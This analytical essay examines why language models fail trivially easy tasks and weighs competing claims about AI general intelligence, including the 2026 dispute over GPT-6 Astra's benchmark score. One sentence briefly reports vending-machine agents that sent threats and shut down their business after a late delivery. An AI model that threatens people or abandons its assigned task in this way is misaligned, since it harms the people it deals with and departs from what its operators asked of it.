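Andrej Karpathy attributes jaggedness to how developers train models. According to The Decoder, he argues that a model's progress on a task depends on whether a computer can verify the result. Computers can check programs and calculations automatically, so a model can practice on millions of examples and get feedback on each. Nobody has a comparable test for a good essay or sound business advice, so abilities should grow faster in programming and mathematics than elsewhere.

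The broad pattern of progress, including recent results in mathematics, fits this. But programming and mathematics also have large amounts of written material and attract heavy investment, so the pattern does not show how much of the progress is due to checkable answers.

A more serious difficulty for Karpathy's account is that many of the tasks models fail are very easy to check. A short program can count the r's in a word or verify the solution to a sliding puzzle. Yet Schepanowski and Ling (2025) found that four language models struggled with the 8 puzzle, a smaller relative of the 15 puzzle. Feedback on their errors helped some of them, but when a program instead supplied only the valid moves, none solved any puzzles. Karpathy's account could still explain these failures if developers had not trained the models on such puzzles. Bhatia's network supports that explanation, since it is far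 smaller than a commercial model and solved nearly all random boards of the 15 puzzle after targeted training.

This does not explain why general training was not already enough. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a forum post that also includes a sliding puzzle among its examples, accepts that models would easily do such tasks after training on them. But it argues that a system that needs separate training for something so simple may not cope with anything really new. The Yale Review quotes a related complaint from Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people."

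People's abilities are uneven too, because people practice some things more than others. A chess champion may be unable to cook, but a player who practices hard chess problems can still give checkmate in one move. Karpathy's account explains which fields models improve fastest in, but a theory of narrow learning is also needed to explain why they fail on easy cases within a field.

### Learning from text without acting

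In an essay for The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell argues that the failures have a deeper cause in how models learn. People are curious, actively look for information, try things out, have bodies and care what happens to them, whereas a language model learns by predicting text. She cites a 2022 essay by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence." Mitchell accepts that language contains an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds. In her view, the strange errors show that if language models have world models at all, these are unlike ours.

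Sutskever had taken the opposite position in 2023, when he said that a network has to learn about the world to predict text well. The taxi network that formed an accurate map from lists of turns alone is a small example.

Lack of a body cannot explain the failures of the small networks, because the 16 tokens that describe the board contain everything relevant to the 15 puzzle. Mitchell's argument fits the car wash question better, since anybody who has washed a car knows that the car has to be there. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 evidently had that knowledge, since it nearly always corrected itself after a follow-up question.

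The part of her argument about active learning has better support. Bhatia's network was trained only on solutions to boards that someone else had chosen. A child with the real puzzle would probably start by sliding one tile out of place and back, and would learn the easy boards first. The taxi network trained on wandering routes learned the map, while those trained only on efficient routes did not. But neither experiment let a network choose its own actions, so they support only the value of varied experience, which a developer could also supply as data.

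The claim about systems trained on language alone also applies less and less to current models, because many learn from pictures too, and developers train some by rewarding them for completing tasks. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games by trying actions, without a body. Defenders of the argument can reply that a small game with fixed rules is a poor substitute for the physical world, and the weak results on simple pictures partly support that reply.

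### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what we would expect if each explanation were the main cause of the failures. Some entries are our inferences rather than predictions from the papers.

| Explanation | Larger models | More reasoning steps | Tools | Targeted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited computation per token | Small gain from extra layers | Large gain on tasks with many steps in sequence | Large gain if a program does the steps | Little gain unless the model learns to write out steps |
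| Accumulating errors | Longer tasks as accuracy per step rises | Gain from checking, but more chances to slip | Large gain, since programs rarely slip | Gain from practice at recovering from errors |
| Many narrow rules | Little gain unless the data are more varied | Gain only if the steps lead to a better rule | Gain if the model sees that its own rule does not apply | Gain on the cases trained, less on other unusual ones |
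| Uneven training | Gain mostly in fields that developers train | Gain mostly in the same fields | Gain where a tool can check the answer | Large gain on any task with a reliable check |
| Text without action | Little gain from more text | Little gain | Gain from tools that let the model act and see the result | Little general gain unless the training involves acting |

The predictions about reasoning steps are the best tested. Reasoning steps helped models greatly with acronyms and ciphers, as the limited-computation explanation predicts. They helped much less with hidden constraints and pictures, which that explanation does not cover. Fewer controlled experiments have tested the effect of tools. GPT-4 did better on letter analogies when it could run code, but part of that gain may have come from its written reasoning.

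Targeted training has worked in several experiments, including those on the reversal curse and on noisy orbits. These successes do little to show which explanation is right, because most of the explanations predict some gain on the trained task. They differ in how far they predict the gain will spread. A useful experiment would add 15-puzzle boards one move from the solution to the training data, then test the network on boards two, five or ten moves away. If narrow rules are the cause, the improvement should fade quickly with distance.

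The effect of size is the hardest to isolate, because companies usually change a model's size, data and training together. In the taxi experiments, a narrower network trained on wandering routes completed 96.7% of its trips without an illegal turn, compared with 91.5% for the wider one. Extra size did not help in that case, but one small task is not enough to predict how size affects commercial models. Nobody appears to have tested the embodiment argument directly by training systems that differ only in whether they can act on the world they are learning about.

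## What the failures imply for claims of general intelligence

Researchers largely agree that language models make some mistakes people would not, but draw opposite conclusions. Some take the mistakes as proof that models lack general intelligence. Others hold that the best models already have it, and that odd mistakes don't rule it out, just as human blunders don't rule it out in people. The two sides argued publicly in 2026, first over a February comment in *Nature* and then over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

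### The argument from non-human failures

The argument against general intelligence has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a system has general intelligence, its competence carries over to cases that differ only trivially from those it can handle.
2. Language models fail in such cases.
3. Therefore, language models do not have general intelligence.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

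Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus defend the first premise in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) originally meant flexible competence that holds up when the task or surroundings change. They cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. In their view, people who announce that AGI has arrived have replaced this standard with scores on fixed sets of questions.

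Melanie Mitchell mainly supports the second premise. In The Yale Review, she objects that most tests report only accuracy, which doesn't show whether a model could handle simple variations on the same questions. Several studies have found that models often cannot. Ilya Sutskever's remark that models generalize "dramatically worse than people" also supports this premise, and he called the problem "very fundamental". But a system could generalize worse than people and still generalize well enough to count as generally intelligent, unless the first premise requires it to match them.

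The argument therefore depends on how often competence has to carry over. If it always has to, the first premise is false, because people also fail, for instance on the Wason card task when the rule is unfamiliar. If it only has to carry over most of the time, the second premise is false for the best models, which correctly answered 96 to 98% of the questions in Humanity's First Exam, including the variations.

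The remaining option is to require that a model's competence carry over to variations of a task about as reliably as a person's. This standard is fair, but applying it takes human scores on the same variations, and few studies have them. Human scores exist for the car wash pairs, and nine of the ten models scored below the human raters.

The second premise is also about language models in general, but each experiment tested particular models. GPT-4o's failures on easy versions of famous puzzles are evidence about GPT-4o, and a newer model may not share them.

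Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that people and models can reach similar answers by judging in different ways. They cite a study in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment. Models tended to give confident verdicts even when the uncertainty was noted in the material. This is relevant to claims of general intelligence because people who know a subject well usually also know the limits of their knowledge.

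Their other evidence is weaker. They cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but that figure depends on how quickly companies adopt AI as well as on what it can do. They also play down models' solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because some of the problems were obscure and the models mostly recombined known techniques. That argument is harder to apply to the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026, which concerns one of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

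### The case that models already qualify

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues in *Nature* (February 2026), answers yes. It defines general intelligence by breadth (abilities in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those domains), but sets no exact threshold. It gives people as the clearest example of general intelligence and a pocket calculator as an example of something without it, however well it calculates.

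According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, the comment does not require a generally intelligent system to be perfect, master every task, work like a human brain or surpass people. Chen's reason is that we credit individual people with general intelligence even though none of them knows everything or can solve every problem, so it would be unfair to ask more of a machine.

The comment then sorts the evidence into three tiers.

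| Tier | What it requires | Do leading models meet it, according to the comment? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert level | Gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent practical and creative reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not required, since hardly any people meet it |

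For the first tier, Johnson mentions a March 2025 experiment in which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual people.

The argument from these tiers to the conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the comment's comparison with how we judge other people. We infer that they understand from how they talk, behave and solve problems, without looking inside their heads to check. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates across tests.

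The tiers run from ordinary conversation to great discoveries, but none of them covers reliability on easy tasks, where the strange errors occur. This omission is harmless when assessing people, but models can succeed at hard tasks and still fail easy ones, so easy tasks would need a tier of their own.

### How the comment answers the objections

In their comment, Chen and colleagues reply to about a dozen objections, several of which relate to strange errors. One objection is that models hallucinate, meaning they state false things as fact. Chen and colleagues answer that people also have false memories, biases and perceptual illusions, often with full confidence, and that newer models hallucinate less.

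That reply answers the claim that a single confident error disqualifies a system, but not the complaint that models make different kinds of errors from people. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Elisa Freschi objects that the word "hallucination" makes two different things sound alike, since a model has merely picked the wrong statistical association and can therefore make mistakes no person would. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can usually say which of their answers are shaky, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. The study of news sources lends some support to the commenter's point.

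Another objection is that models need enormous amounts of text to learn concepts that children pick up from a few examples. Chen and colleagues compare two equally strong chess masters, one of whom took ten years to reach that level and the other one year. The comparison is sound if general intelligence is what a system can do now, but not if it is the ability to pick up new skills, because the slow learner then has less of it. Much of the later argument about Astra depended on this choice of definition.

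Some critics hold that language models lack a world model. The comment replies that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. Experiments that make small changes to a question test this ability, for example by asking whether to drive to the car wash for a wash or for a gift card. By the comment's standard, a language model that gives the same advice in both cases has a faulty model of that small part of the world, although the better models now get most such pairs right.

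Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models lack bodies by pointing out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, without any loss of intelligence. Daniel Story finds their comment inconsistent. They start from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", but treat it as human-centered bias when critics point to tasks that involve movement or the physical world. If human abilities set the standard, reading a cluttered picture should count too. The word "almost" allows exceptions, but Chen and colleagues don't explain how many or which.

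Chen and colleagues concede that models do not set their own goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave accurate answers only when asked. Will Conner finds this answer too brief. He thinks it plausible that general intelligence requires a system to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. Altered problems directly test only the first of these conditions. The vending-machine agents that kept sending threats or closed their business after a late delivery are better evidence on the other two.

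### Whether a known mechanism changes the inference

Several critics reject the comparison with how we judge people. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter in *Nature*, argues that it wrongly treats the human mind and language models as equally mysterious. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behavior, so intelligence is the only explanation available. Engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens. Vannacci argues that this already explains the models' behavior, and that a claim of intelligence would require behavior that token prediction cannot fully explain.

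No physical system could pass this test once scientists understood how the system worked. People would not stop being intelligent if neuroscientists explained human behavior completely in terms of cells and signals. The known principle also explains less than Vannacci suggests, since it did not determine which of the taxi networks formed an accurate map. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment with three others, says of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful".

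The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that intelligence cannot consist in behavior. He imagines a table that lists a sensible reply to every possible input. A machine that looked up its replies there would converse as well as a person, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ inputs of just 100 tokens, and the observable universe has only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but replies that his point is conceptual.

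He also thinks that the same behavior can be good evidence of intelligence in a person and poor evidence in a machine. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to recognize fruit, but not if a lot of people have been making convincing imitations. Probability theory gives a way to write this down:

odds after seeing the behavior = odds before × *P*(behavior | intelligent) / *P*(behavior | not intelligent)

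Suppose that 90% of people who understand a subject pass an exam in it, and only 3% of those who don't. A pass then multiplies the odds that someone understands the subject by 30. Now suppose that a program with understanding would also pass 90% of the time, but one without it would pass 60% of the time because it had absorbed so many similar questions. A pass then multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Two people can therefore agree about a model's exam results but disagree about how strongly they indicate understanding, because they assume different pass rates for programs without it.

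A model that repeats the old solution to a puzzle after someone has made the puzzle trivial is behaving as we would expect if it were recalling text rather than working out the answer. Failures that humans do not show are therefore evidence about how a model reaches its answers, including its correct ones, and they are more useful as evidence of this kind than as disqualifications. By the same reasoning, recall becomes a much less likely explanation when a model solves a problem that no one had solved before.

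Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, treats such evidence as irrelevant. He objects that the comment defines intelligence by "cognitive" tasks without defining "cognitive", and that its definition cannot distinguish intelligence from imitation, just as defining gold as a yellowish metal fails to distinguish it from pyrite. He defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He argues that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning, and so can no more become intelligent by improving than stage magicians can acquire real magic by improving their tricks.

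Feser takes the fact that people can trip models up as a sign that the models don't understand their own words. But his position does not depend on these failures, because he says that further training would only make the imitation more convincing. If no success could count as evidence of intelligence, the failures add nothing to his argument, and they give a reader who doubts his claim about symbols and meaning no reason to accept it.

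Other philosophers were more sympathetic to the comment. In the Leiter Reports discussion *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote that LLMs had reached human-level intelligence more than two years earlier. The blog post *Turing cycles* argues that human-level intelligence consists of several related abilities, so LLMs have it in one sense and not in another.

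### Human illusions and blind spots

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that odd failures on one or a few tasks cannot show that a machine lacks general intelligence. They draw a comparison with visual illusions. People see two lines of equal length as unequal if one ends in arrowheads and the other in forks. A being without human eyes might find this mistake absurd, but nobody thinks it shows that people lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose the term "strange intelligence" for a system whose strengths and weaknesses follow an unfamiliar pattern, and they expect even very capable systems to fail occasionally at something obvious.

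Some researchers define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. They reject any single scale for ranking machines against people, because any way of listing and weighing all possible goals would be arbitrary. People also succeed in only a narrow range of environments, and are much worse than dolphins at echolocation, for example.

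The comparison with illusions only partly works. A person who measures the two lines still sees them as unequal but no longer believes it, and can work around the illusion from then on. Some model failures are similar. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually corrected its advice about the car wash when asked how the car would get washed, although the user had to ask the question that exposed the mistake. But models that miscounted the legs of an altered animal improved by only about two points when told to check their answers.

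Illusions also occur only with special drawings and conditions, and rarely interfere with people's work. The argument from non-human failures would be much stronger if one current model failed in many unrelated areas that people find easy. The published evidence does not quite show this. The failures cover letters, puzzles, pictures, hidden constraints and long tasks, but they come from dozens of models released over several years, and many of the older failures have since disappeared. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's rule also limits arguments for general intelligence, since a high IQ test score does not show that a model has the wide abilities that tend to go with such a score in people.

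### What passing an exam shows

Tests made for people rest on assumptions about people. One assumption behind a bar exam, as Mitchell points out, is that candidates have not memorized thousands of books and large parts of the internet. Another is that candidates misunderstand the law only in the usual human ways. Keystone sets rest on this second assumption too, and it may not hold for models.

A correct answer can also come from the wrong feature. Mitchell describes a network, reported in 2018, that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included one. The accuracy score alone would not have revealed this.

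These doubts weaken the comment's expert tier, which relies heavily on olympiads and exam-like problems, but they matter least in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes problem had no known solution, so a correct proof could not have come from an answer in the training data. Success of this kind is good evidence of depth in one domain, but not of breadth across domains.

Critics warn against inferring general ability when a model passes the bar exam, because that inference assumes abilities go together in models as they do in people. They less often notice that the same objection applies to inferring general incompetence from failures on easy tasks. We would expect a person who could not count the r's in "strawberry" to have trouble with most schoolwork, but the same error in a model predicts very little about what else it will get wrong. A failure on an easy question therefore shows that the model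 cannot be trusted on that kind of question, but is weak evidence of general incompetence.

### When a sceptic moves to a new failure

Models have repeatedly stopped making the errors that critics made famous, and critics have then found others. Defenders of the models call this moving the goalposts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that mastery of chess seemed a high point of the human mind until a computer achieved it. They quote "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore," a remark attributed to John McCarthy, a founder of AI research.

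The psychologist Steven Pinker defends the critics. He thinks it makes no sense to fix one test for an empirical question forever, and that researchers should design more sensitive tests as they learn more about a phenomenon. He credits Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis with doing this for language models.

Both descriptions can be accurate, depending on what the critic claimed. A critic who said that no language model would ever solve a certain kind of puzzle is wrong once a model solves new puzzles of that kind. But if the critic said that models lack some general ability and used the puzzle only to illustrate it, it is fair to ask whether the model acquired that ability or just learned to solve the puzzle. The ARC series is a good example of the second kind of criticism, because success on the first version did not at first carry over to the third. Once Astra did well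 on the third version too, the earlier low scores were no longer evidence of a permanent limit.

An example from the Leiter Reports discussion shows how hard it can be to tell the cases apart. One commenter describes a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asks chatbots to draw a possum and label some of its body parts. The models draw the animal well but place the labels more or less at random, so that "ear" may point to a foot. The commenter takes this to show that models know only text. Another, who works on computer vision, replies that developers had probably added image processing late and without much thought, and expects the error to disappear within one to three years. If it does, the claim that models of this general type cannot connect words with things will be refuted, but the more modest claim that text alone was not enough will still stand, since the fix would have come from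 training on pictures.

Finding a new failure has become weak evidence on its own. If a model gets one easy question in 10,000 wrong and a million people each try a different one, about 100 of them will find a failure. If the model improved tenfold, about ten still would. Failures should take longer to find as models improve, so critics and defenders would both learn more from recording the number of attempts than from collecting the failures. Critics can also avoid the charge of moving the goalposts by stating beforehand which result would change their minds.

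### A profile instead of a verdict

Researchers can measure many abilities separately instead of asking whether a model has general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) describes AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It draws ten areas of ability from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading theory of human intelligence. These include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, several kinds of memory, vision, hearing and speed. Each area contributes up to 10 points, for a maximum of 100.

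GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which fits the shop-running agents' reliance on notes. The scores are about a year old and don't measure Astra.

Adding the ten scores reduces a very uneven profile to one total, which depends on the method used to combine them. If we instead took the geometric mean, the tenth root of the scores' product, GPT-5's zero for memory would make its overall score zero. Using the sum assumes that memory is one useful ability among ten, whereas using the geometric mean assumes that general intelligence requires it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict this kind of problem for every such index, since someone can always propose another equally plausible weighting. The profile is therefore more informative than the total.

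A profile of scores in ten areas also misses much of the unevenness that produces non-human failures, because that unevenness can occur within a single area. A model with full marks in mathematics could still fail a trivial variation of a question it answered correctly. To detect this, evaluators would need to include altered versions of the questions in each area and report how often the model gets every version of a question right.

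### Models as cultural technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, compares language models with writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, asking how intelligent a model is would be like asking how intelligent a library is. Mitchell, who presents the view sympathetically in The Yale Review, adds that scientists who picture a model as an individual mind will naturally give it IQ tests, and that the field's name encourages them. In the 1950s, McCarthy wanted to call the field "artificial intelligence", while Herbert Simon and Allen Newell preferred "complex information processing".

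If a language model is seen as a kind of library, its strange errors need no special explanation. A library has a lot on common subjects and little on rare ones, and GPT-4 could likewise decode ciphers that people often write about but not ones they ignore. On this view, the errors reflect gaps in the material rather than stupidity. The view also fits models' tendency to answer an altered puzzle as if it were the familiar version.

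The comparison to a library fits less well when models solve problems whose answers are in no document. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of games it had never seen, in fewer actions than people typically needed, which a library cannot do. Defenders of the comparison can reply that Astra used methods of exploration and reasoning that people had recorded, but trained scientists also rely on such methods. The comparison seems more useful for describing how models affect society, for instance in copyright disputes, than for predicting what they can do.

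A contributor to the Leiter Reports discussion asks what exactly is supposed to be intelligent. A company decides where one model ends and the next begins, and two conversations with the same model share no memory. This ambiguity affects how test results are interpreted. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 37 points when different software managed its memory, so anyone judging Astra has to specify whether they mean the network alone or the network together with that software.

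### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%.

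Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Huang mentioned the 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips used to train Astra. Nvidia makes those chips, so he had a commercial reason to welcome the result. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus's reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

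Marcus was right that the claim of general intelligence lacks a definition, whatever Astra can do. Nobody can check the claim without one, and Brockman's decision to leave the matter to users doesn't provide one.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's benchmark score of 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two models had played with different software. On the Standard harness, which Sol had used, Astra scored 62.7%. That is a smaller advance than reported, but still about eight times Sol's score.

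ARC Prize, which runs the test, called Astra a major step but did not claim that it was AGI. It had said when it launched the games that mastering them would not prove AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra arguably met the efficiency requirement within the games, where it needed fewer actions than people. It has not met the requirement to acquire any human skill, because small games with fixed rules cover few of the skills that people can learn. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test measures one specific part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for something general.

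Forrester, a consultancy, also criticizes Marcus for changing his standard. It points out that he helped develop the ten-area definition, but in the argument over Astra he used ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence. The criticism has some force, because a model that fails a requirement beyond nearly all people may still have general intelligence in the ordinary sense. But the requirements cannot have been a response to Astra if Marcus published them before its release.

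Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions, as the table shows.

| | What general intelligence requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to an individual person's | Models had it by early 2026 |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Robust competence that transfers to new situations | Models did not have it when they replied |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The abilities of a well-educated adult in ten areas | GPT-5 had 57% |
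| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not claimed for Astra |
| Brockman and Huang | No definition in their announcements | Reached |

How much a failure counts against general intelligence depends on the definition. The later GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, made errors in Humanity's First Exam that recurred in a few families of questions about difficult pictures. Chen and colleagues would call this a blind spot like those people have. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would call it a systematic failure, which general intelligence is supposed to resist. Under ARC Prize's definition, the test would be whether Astra could learn to read such pictures from as few examples as a person needs, and no one has published that experiment.
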